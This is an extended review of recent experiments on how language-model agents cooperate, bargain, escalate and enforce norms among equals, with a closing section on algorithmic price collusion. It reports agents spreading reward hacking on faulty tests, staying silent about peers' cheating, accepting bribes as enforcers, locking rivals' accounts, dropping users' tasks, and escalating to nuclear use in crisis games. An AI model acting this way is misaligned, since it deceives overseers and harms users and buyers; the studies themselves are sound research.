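In Borah's game an agent has to give something up to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that sacrifice. Ten agents running on the same model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents usually held. An agent could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. A public directory showed who held what, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent gains nothing by refusing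 to help, so the game is not a social dilemma.

A simple program, which always asks, sends and submits, completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, and those on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 132. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103, or 50 percent of the program's total, while the more capable o3 completed only 34, or 17 percent. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, with a p-value of 0.71. These results show no sign that more capable models cooperate better, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

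Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether agents were unable or unwilling to help. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so its agents could do the rest of the job. When a program made all the requests and the agents answered them, o3 reached only 15 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 percent. They conclude that agents running on o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information from one another.

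This conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. Its agents answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, yet their output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when a program made the requests. Automatic requests should have helped, or at least done no harm. Perhaps the agents responded differently because there were so many requests.

The remedies depended on what had gone wrong. A small bonus for each piece of information sent helped models that had withheld it, and explicit instructions to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that handled the task badly. Hiding the agents' relative progress helped some models and hurt others. The researchers think hiding it made the weaker cooperators less competitive. If so, showing evenly matched agents how close they are can make them compete even when they have nothing to gain by it.

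These agents had the same model and role, and nearly equal resources. A balance of power might stop such agents from attacking one another, but it would not make them share information.

### When equals need to act differently

All ten agents in that experiment should have done the same thing, but other problems require equals to act differently, which their similarity can make harder. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource, such as electricity, from a system that could serve only one or two of them. An agent scored +1 for requesting when there was room or for staying out when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise.

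With four agents and two places, the system is overloaded when three or four agents make requests. If each agent decides by tossing a coin, this happens in 31.25 percent of rounds. Agents running on smaller language models overloaded the system in 53.8 percent of rounds, and agents on larger ones in 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson think these rates are higher because agents that reason alike about the same history tend to make the same choice. They recommend building real randomness into the final decision.

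That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers gave many agents personalities, which strongly affected the results. With three agents and one place, groups of optimists overloaded the system in 89 percent of rounds, while groups of cautious agents did so in 25 percent, about the same rate as random choice. Personalities and other settings also varied between the runs with large and small models, so the difference between 72.5 and 53.8 percent may have little to do with model size.

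The paper's subtitle misleadingly describes "'Lord of the Flies' tribalism" emerging among the agents. After 43 runs, Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by their behaviour. Nearly half made requests in most rounds, a quarter seldom did, and the rest fell in between. These "tribes" are statistical categories that combine agents from different runs. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models, so they had no group to be loyal to. The categories are also hard to reconcile with the main result. In the four-agent runs with large models, overloads occurred in nearly three-quarters of rounds, yet 19 of 20 agents fell into a category that contributed little to them.

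### How a gap in valuations ends cooperation

Agents sometimes cooperate while they are nearly equal but stop abruptly as they become less equal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found this with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, agents buy a good whose unit price equals the total quantity they buy. When two agents each value a unit at 15, selfish play leads each to buy 5 units and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75 units, the price falls and each earns about 28. But the game is a social dilemma, because an agent that buys 5.625 units while the other still buys 3.75 earns about 32.

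Two agents cut their purchases from 5 units each to 3.75 within five rounds. When the researchers made one of them overbuy, the other retaliated in the same round, then returned to 3.75 as soon as the first cut back. Cooperation weakened in the second-to-last round and disappeared in the last.

The researchers then made the good worth more to one agent than to the other. When the gap was small, the agents still treated each other as equals, and to do so, the agent that valued the good less bought less or more than was in its immediate interest. When the gap was large, both played selfishly. The change was sudden, but Yao and colleagues give no figure for the gap at which it happened. They suggest that agents stop treating each other as equals once doing so requires them to give up too much.

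The payoffs explain why equal treatment would fail so soon. If one agent values a unit at 15 and the other at less than about 14.1, the first earns more when both play selfishly than it ever could if both bought the same amount. The two could still cooperate. If the second agent values a unit at 12, selfish play leads them to buy 6 and 3 units and earn 36 and 9. If they cut back to 5.5 and 2.75 units, they would earn about 37.1 and 10.3. They would only have to accept unequal quantities. Unequal pairs of people had a similar difficulty in the experiments by Hauser and colleagues.

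The cooperation depended heavily on instructions. Agents played selfishly when told to maximise their profit in the current round only. The prompt that the paper prints for cooperative play, written for a related bidding game, says that everyone gains from low bids and tells the agent to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation, which is close to telling it to play tit-for-tat. In larger groups, agents also needed to see what each of the others did. They failed to cooperate when they could see only the total, even though the total determines the price.

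### Stronger and weaker models at the bargaining table

Every agent in the games above faced copies of itself or agents of the same model. Negotiation experiments can put stronger and weaker models on opposite sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on supply-chain bargaining in which one side has information the other lacks. More capable models increased the total value of the deals, but who got the larger share depended mainly on which company had made each model and which opponent it faced. The maker could matter more than the difference in capability. Weaker models accounted for most of the agreements the study counts as unsafe.

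Two systems with the same test scores could therefore get very different shares, and a weaker system might get more than a stronger one, so rankings of AI models are a poor guide to this kind of power.

Bargaining strength also comes from circumstances. A seller with another good offer and plenty of time can hold out for a better price than one who must sell today. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied both factors, including cases where both sides were equally strong or equally weak. The models mostly ignored these factors. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer when it had the advantage. Only GPT-4.1-nano became firmer when it was strong. These models are now old, and newer ones may use their advantages better.

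Better information did not reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately, but often failed to use it to their own advantage. The final terms depended largely on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made their individual moves look more strategic but did not make the deals more efficient.

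These agents did not exploit weaker partners, but their agreements may still be unstable. In Powell's model, peace depends on terms that reflect what each side could get by fighting. If AI negotiators settle on terms that reflect who spoke first, a strong system may get much less than it could win by fighting. Once it or a more strategic successor noticed, it would have a reason to reject the agreement.

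### Surprise attacks between equals

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested Hobbes's worry about first strikes using agents with the same model, role and payoffs. In each round an agent could attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, but any attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later.

Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each of four models under each of four conditions. In the basic version, the agents were not told how many rounds there would be. War broke out in 52 of the 80 games (65 percent), and in all but one of those it began in the first round. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it guaranteed avoiding the worst payoff. When agents were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. Some agents reasoned that they would attack in the last round, so there was no point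 in holding back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

With three agents instead of two, war broke out in 81.3 percent of games. Part of this increase is expected, since one attack is enough to start a war and more agents could launch one. But the number of agents alone can't explain why Anthropic's Sonnet, which never went to war in the basic version, did so in 6 of 20 games with three agents. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, having more systems discourages attack because an attacker must defeat them all, whereas in these games an additional agent was mainly another possible attacker.

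When the two agents could send each other messages, the rate of war fell to 42.5 percent. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side attack without announcing it a round in advance. This looks like the beginning of a norm, although the promise was not binding.

However, the messages themselves can't explain most of the fall, because agents could read them only from the second round on, and 33 of the 34 wars in this condition began in the first. War broke out in the first round of 64 percent of games without messages and 41 percent of games with them. Agents may have expected communication to make cooperation easier, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game sound friendlier.

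Differences between models were as large as those between conditions. Across all four conditions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 percent of games and Sonnet in 32.5 percent. Equally matched agents often attacked, but Chupilkin never made one side stronger, so the experiment does not show whether unequal agents would attack more or less often.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) contains the most detailed crisis games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

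At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

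Payne kept the balance of forces the same in every game. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each was therefore stronger in one kind of force, and both could do terrible damage. These games show that the power to retaliate did not produce restraint, but they can't show whether more equal forces would have helped.

An advantage in weapons alone did little to help a model win. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the nuclear power but lost all four games against other models, because its opponents learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and escalated much further. A known end was also dangerous in Chupilkin's experiment. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, though, because only some scenarios had deadlines.

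The three games between copies of the same model ended very differently. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. One copy warned that "nuclear parity means any further escalation risks catastrophic outcomes", then chose a large nuclear campaign in the same turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, the only game of the 21 in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Games between identical models can therefore end at either extreme. But these are single games, and GPT-5.2 did not face the same crisis as Claude.

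The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and accidents only made actions more extreme. In one scenario, both leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. A model that is trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate, so the 95 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

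Later work on single decisions finds much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, each with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's because they are shares of individual answers, whereas Payne counted games in which a weapon was used at least once over many turns.

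Jensen and colleagues came closer to varying power by placing different real countries in the same scenario. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. But a country's name suggests its reputation and type of government as well as its arsenal, so this result does not isolate the effect of strength.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) deals with the opposite of parity. Only one of two fictional states has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the other state and ends the game. The model advises the armed state in the final round, after nine rounds of scripted escalation. The researchers varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The researchers didn't test a version in which both states had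 nuclear weapons, so the study can't show what effect a threat of retaliation would have had.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models play roles in a crisis over Greenland. The United States, the strongest member of an alliance, pressures Denmark, and the other members must decide whether to enforce the alliance's norms against it. Models from Chinese companies weighed power differently from Western models. As with the North Korean result, strength is confounded with a real country's identity. A cleaner test would use the same model on both sides of a single fictional crisis and change only the weapons.

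### How prompts and model versions change the results

A company's models can look peaceful in one game and aggressive in another. In Chupilkin's experiment, Sonnet was the least warlike model and GPT-5 the most. In Payne's, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Some of the model versions differed, but the games also rewarded different things. Predicting how a model will treat its equals from one set of rules would be unwise.

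Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran repeated social dilemmas in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. Cooperation also changed when the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the strategic problem the same. Two agents with equal power might therefore cooperate or fight depending on the wording of their instructions.

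A language model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Researchers who run one game per pairing, or five runs per condition, can easily mistake such variation for a stable tendency.

Results for older models also don't necessarily apply to newer ones. The most recent models named in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are a generation behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The theory of repeated games assumes that players take into account how many rounds remain, and models differ in whether they do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese family of models, on a public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end,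 as the theory suggests, but they did not contribute less when told they were in the last round. They seem to have responded to the general type of game without taking into account what the final round implied. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini did take this into account, and they attacked.

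## Which norms spread among AI agents of equal standing

Agents in the bargaining and crisis games dealt with one or a few opponents at a time. Norms involve larger groups, whose members copy, object to or ignore what others do. Brin expects ethics to emerge from mutual scrutiny when no single AI system is in charge. Researchers have observed how language-model agents affect one another's conduct, mostly in groups where every agent runs on the same model.

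### A convention that no agent chose

The simplest kind of norm is a convention, such as driving on the left, which everyone has reason to follow as long as the others do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), agents play a *naming game*. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents see the results of their own last five games but don't know they belong to a population, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

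Matches are rare at first. But agents tend to repeat a letter that has worked, so a letter with slightly more users produces more matches and gains still more users. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters are interchangeable, but some won far more often than others, even with models whose agents had no favourite at the start. A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 51 percent of the time in their first game and 49 percent in their second, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In their third game, they chose it 56 percent of the time.

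The bias came partly from how agents reacted to two failures in a row. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 percent of cases. Agents with the mirror-image history chose Q in only 45 percent of cases, although the two rates would be equal without bias. A developer who tested a single agent with no history would find no bias, even though the population drifts towards M.

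Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established convention holds up by adding "committed" agents that always played the other letter. These agents could overturn the convention when they made up as little as 2 percent of the population with Llama 3, but had to make up as much as 67 percent with Llama 2. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 percent. Agents with equal power can therefore have very unequal influence if some of them never adapt. With Llama 3.1, populations that began by agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

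These models are old, but the study shows that equals can agree on a rule without a leader. No agent in a naming game can gain by breaking the convention, so the study doesn't test whether equals would keep a rule that goes against their interests.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a rule that agents could gain by breaking. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, though about four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

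Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer.

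When Vaid's agents worked alone, only 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating could also start by itself. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

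Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison may slightly overstate contagion, because an agent that cheats early can end up with cheating neighbours because it influenced them. Vaid avoided this problem in several other experiments by planting a cheat in the shared record. In one, 81 of 84 agents copied a planted cheat marked as accepted.

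### Why rejecting the cheat did little

An accepted cheat gives other agents a sign that cheating is allowed and a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the sign but leaves the method visible. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

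The method mattered because every honest solution failed. Seeing six honest teammates fail, without being shown how to cheat, raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record works better than labelling them.

Warnings were more effective, but only if they came early. When the record carried no labels, 20 percent of agents cheated after an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In a test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

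The acceptance came from an automatic check, so the teams were under some authority. Brin's competitive arenas depend on referees. Here the check was the referee, and its one mistake did more to spread cheating than the agents' equality did to stop it.

It is less clear whether the cheating became a lasting norm. If they stayed in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

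Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so resistance to copying may depend on the setting and the model version as well as the developer.

### Why teams miss what a single agent would catch

Agents can also do harm by leaving a problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

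The two goals conflict. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs an average of at least $1,445 across all 100 patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. How a model behaved when working alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team.

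Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix it once they knew. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers observed the behaviours in transcripts instead of varying them. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

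Having specialists, fellow coders or the manager critique the work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either. The teams did better when the manager named one coder as safety lead and let that agent change any file. They did best when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document.

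A reviewer could approve a piece of work or send it back, but the harm often appeared only when all the pieces ran together. When all eight coders were responsible for the whole program, each could still assume that another would act. The safety lead, however, had a duty to check the finished program and the authority to repair it. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it did not make them test more.

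The safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so the members of these teams remained equally capable even though one had a special role. This suggests that equality of capability and equality of role should be considered separately. The original teams were not strictly equal in role either, because they already had a manager.

### One agent per user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person but drew on one limited resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers submitted jobs to a computing budget too small for all of them. In another, programmers' agents competed to get their work into a software release. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

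The table gives the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent cases in which both the urgent patient and the displaced patient got a suitable appointment. The agents in the teams could communicate.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
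| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. By contrast, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. Respecting one another's jobs may have been a decent norm, but it meant that nobody decided which jobs mattered most.

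The comparison does not isolate the effect of equality, because the coordinator also saw every request in one place and had no particular user to favour. The attempted remedies are more informative. In the computing budget case, adding a lead to the Claude teams improved results at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice. In the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's, when the agents had firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers reported.

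A fourth setting, in which agents placed group food orders and made bookings, needed a different fix. The researchers reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request. Letting only a lead agent complete the order helped no more than trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate from 46 to 73 percent. Equal agents seldom produced a common rule themselves, though they could follow one well once somebody supplied it.

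### Whether peers expose one another

Brin's proposal depends on AI systems reporting each other's faults. In Vaid's experiments, the researchers set up certain agents to give warnings, so the results show that warnings help but not that agents volunteer them. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this more directly. They formed 420 teams of three agents from seven models and gave every agent a coding task that it could not solve honestly. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did.

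Of the 420 agents in those 140 teams, 332 read the message. They posted only 11 replies or other messages in the chats, and only two agents, both running on Claude Opus 5.5, urged the cheater to confess. Most stayed silent partly because their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks with one another.

Agents were more open in their final reports to the user, where about 126 of the 420 mentioned the cheating. Judging by the reporting rates, the two Claude models wrote about 108 of those reports. Agents on the other five models reported the cheating between 0 and 20 percent of the time. The Claude agents, which reported it most often, never cheated themselves and so had no cheating of their own to hide. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no clear difference to reporting.

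A good example had more effect than reproach. Across all models, 63 percent of agents cheated when the fourth agent was silent, 66 percent when it admitted cheating, and 56 percent when it said it had reported the faulty test. Some models always or never cheated, so these averages understate the effect on the others. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 78, 98 and 45 percent. Some agents described cheating as "the team norm" after reading one message from a teammate.

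Punishment among equals has also worked poorly. When Teo let agents pay to punish others in a public goods game, an option that sustains cooperation among people, contributions did not improve at any model size. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a second dilemma that may cause enforcement to fail, in which each agent would prefer that another agent pay to punish. In a real incident in 2026, agents shared security exploits on a message board and carried out an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

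The most encouraging result for parity comes from an experiment in which agents could disable each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

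The agents were equally matched in every run, so parity can't explain why the newer model's agents made peace. Some of the truces were also bad for some users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their own users had set.

### Rewards for informers

Brin could fairly reply that hardly any of these agents had a reason to police the others. Agents in the experiments by Vaid or Ozer and colleagues received nothing for exposing a cheat, whereas Brin would reward informers with memory or processor space. But in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that did gain by exposing their rivals, and those agents did not always police honestly.

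The agents competed for social-media attention, chatbot users or fish from a shared lake. At first, any report removed its target from the game, leaving more for the rest. Half the agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, which made them more likely to break rules. In the social-media and chatbot contests, these agents filed many false reports, and reporting removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as the others. In the fishing game, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by one agent directly harms the others.

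Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small model check reports and by tracking each agent's reliability. In their most robust scheme, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at two-thirds. If k is 3, one false report halves that, and the agent needs six accurate reports to recover. After two false reports it needs eighteen. This scheme ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests, but it still relied on a checker outside the contest.

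An agent that enforces a norm may need monitoring too. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five agents, the leader, could fine the others. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered them bribes, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. Leaders running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely received bribes, but they punished so inefficiently that much of the gain from cooperation was lost. Making the bribe offers and fines public did not reliably help, and it lowered the group's earnings when one agent persistently contributed nothing and offered a small bribe.

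A simple calculation indicates how large Brin's reward would have to be. Suppose two equal systems each gain g per round by cheating while both keep quiet. If one informs, it collects a reward B on top of that round's g, but its rival informs on it from then on and neither gains anything more. Silence is worth g/(1 − δ) and informing is worth g + B, so informing pays only if

B > δg/(1 − δ).

The reward must exceed one round's gain from cheating if the continuation probability δ is 0.5, and nine rounds' gain if δ is 0.9.

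An experiment could test this by giving agents repeated chances to cheat a simulated customer. The researchers would need to detect every cheat without relying on the agents' reports. They would independently vary whether accurate reports earn a reward, whether the agents are equal in capability and resources, and whether the agents can talk privately and retaliate against informers. Some groups should mix models from different companies, since copies of one model may cheat or stay silent together. Replacing an agent midway would also be useful, because *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion can persist after a partner changes.

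The main measure should be the customer's losses, with true and false reports counted separately. The results would strongly support Brin's expectation if rewards reduced those losses more among equals than among unequal agents, even when the agents could agree to keep quiet. If rewards worked equally well in both kinds of group, the improvement would be due to the rewards and the checker rather than parity. If equals used private messages to agree to stay silent, or took turns reporting trivial faults to collect the reward, parity would have made the customer worse off.

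## Pricing algorithms: cooperation between sellers at buyers' expense

A cartel is a group of sellers who keep prices high instead of competing. Any member could win customers from the others by charging less, so the sellers face a social dilemma. A cartel that lasts has solved it. Its members expect one another to keep prices high, and they punish those who cut them. This roughly satisfies the first three links in the claim about parity, but it fails the fourth, because the sellers cooperate to charge buyers more.

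*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four identical sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round if they compete, or charges 2.05 and earns 0.20 if they price like a single monopolist. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each of them with 0.08. If the four respond to any cut by competing forever, as Grim would, they can keep the monopoly price whenever δ is at least about 0.56. Buyers then pay 54 percent more than under competition, and the share who buy nothing rises from 2 to 24 percent. The sellers can maintain this price because they are equally able to punish one another, which buyers can't do to them.

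Pricing is also the only area where researchers can study programs of this kind at scale among real customers. Nearly all the other evidence about cooperation between AI agents comes from games and simulated tasks. A study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

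Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), this is legal in most jurisdictions, so competition law offers buyers little protection if programs learn to do it by themselves.

### How programs learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues had two simulated sellers leave their pricing to *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates, for every combination of last period's prices, how much profit each possible price will bring in the long run. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program corrects one of them:

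new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program starts with no knowledge of the market, experiments with random prices at first, and can't communicate with its rival.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit per seller, π, with the profit under competition, π_N, and under monopoly, π_M:

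profit gain = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

The gain runs from 0 (full competition) to 1 (full monopoly). The programs reached 0.85 in the main experiment, and the average gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled down, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the original cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut first lost money overall. This is the kind of punishment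 seen in repeated games, though much milder and shorter than Grim. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not punish, prices came close to the competitive level.

### Unequal costs reduce collusion only slightly

If collusion depends on parity between sellers, inequality should protect buyers. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering one seller's cost while keeping the other's at 1. The profit gain fell from 0.85 with equal costs to 0.76 when the lower cost was 0.5, and to 0.71 when it was 0.25. Differences in demand for the two products had a similar effect.

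Even this small drop may not mean that unequal sellers found it harder to coordinate. Maximising joint profit would have required the low-cost seller to take over much of the high-cost seller's business, and the programs had no way to compensate the high-cost seller. They instead settled on prices that favoured the high-cost seller, whose profit rose over the competitive level by a larger factor than its rival's. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also finds that the less efficient firm gains more from collusion when firms compete on price.

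The number of sellers had a larger effect. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, partly because larger tables are harder to learn. Even with four sellers, profits were more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### Whether learning takes too long to matter

At a typical setting, the Q-learning programs took about 850,000 periods to converge, which would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. No business would wait that long, but the programs began to raise their profits well before they finished learning.

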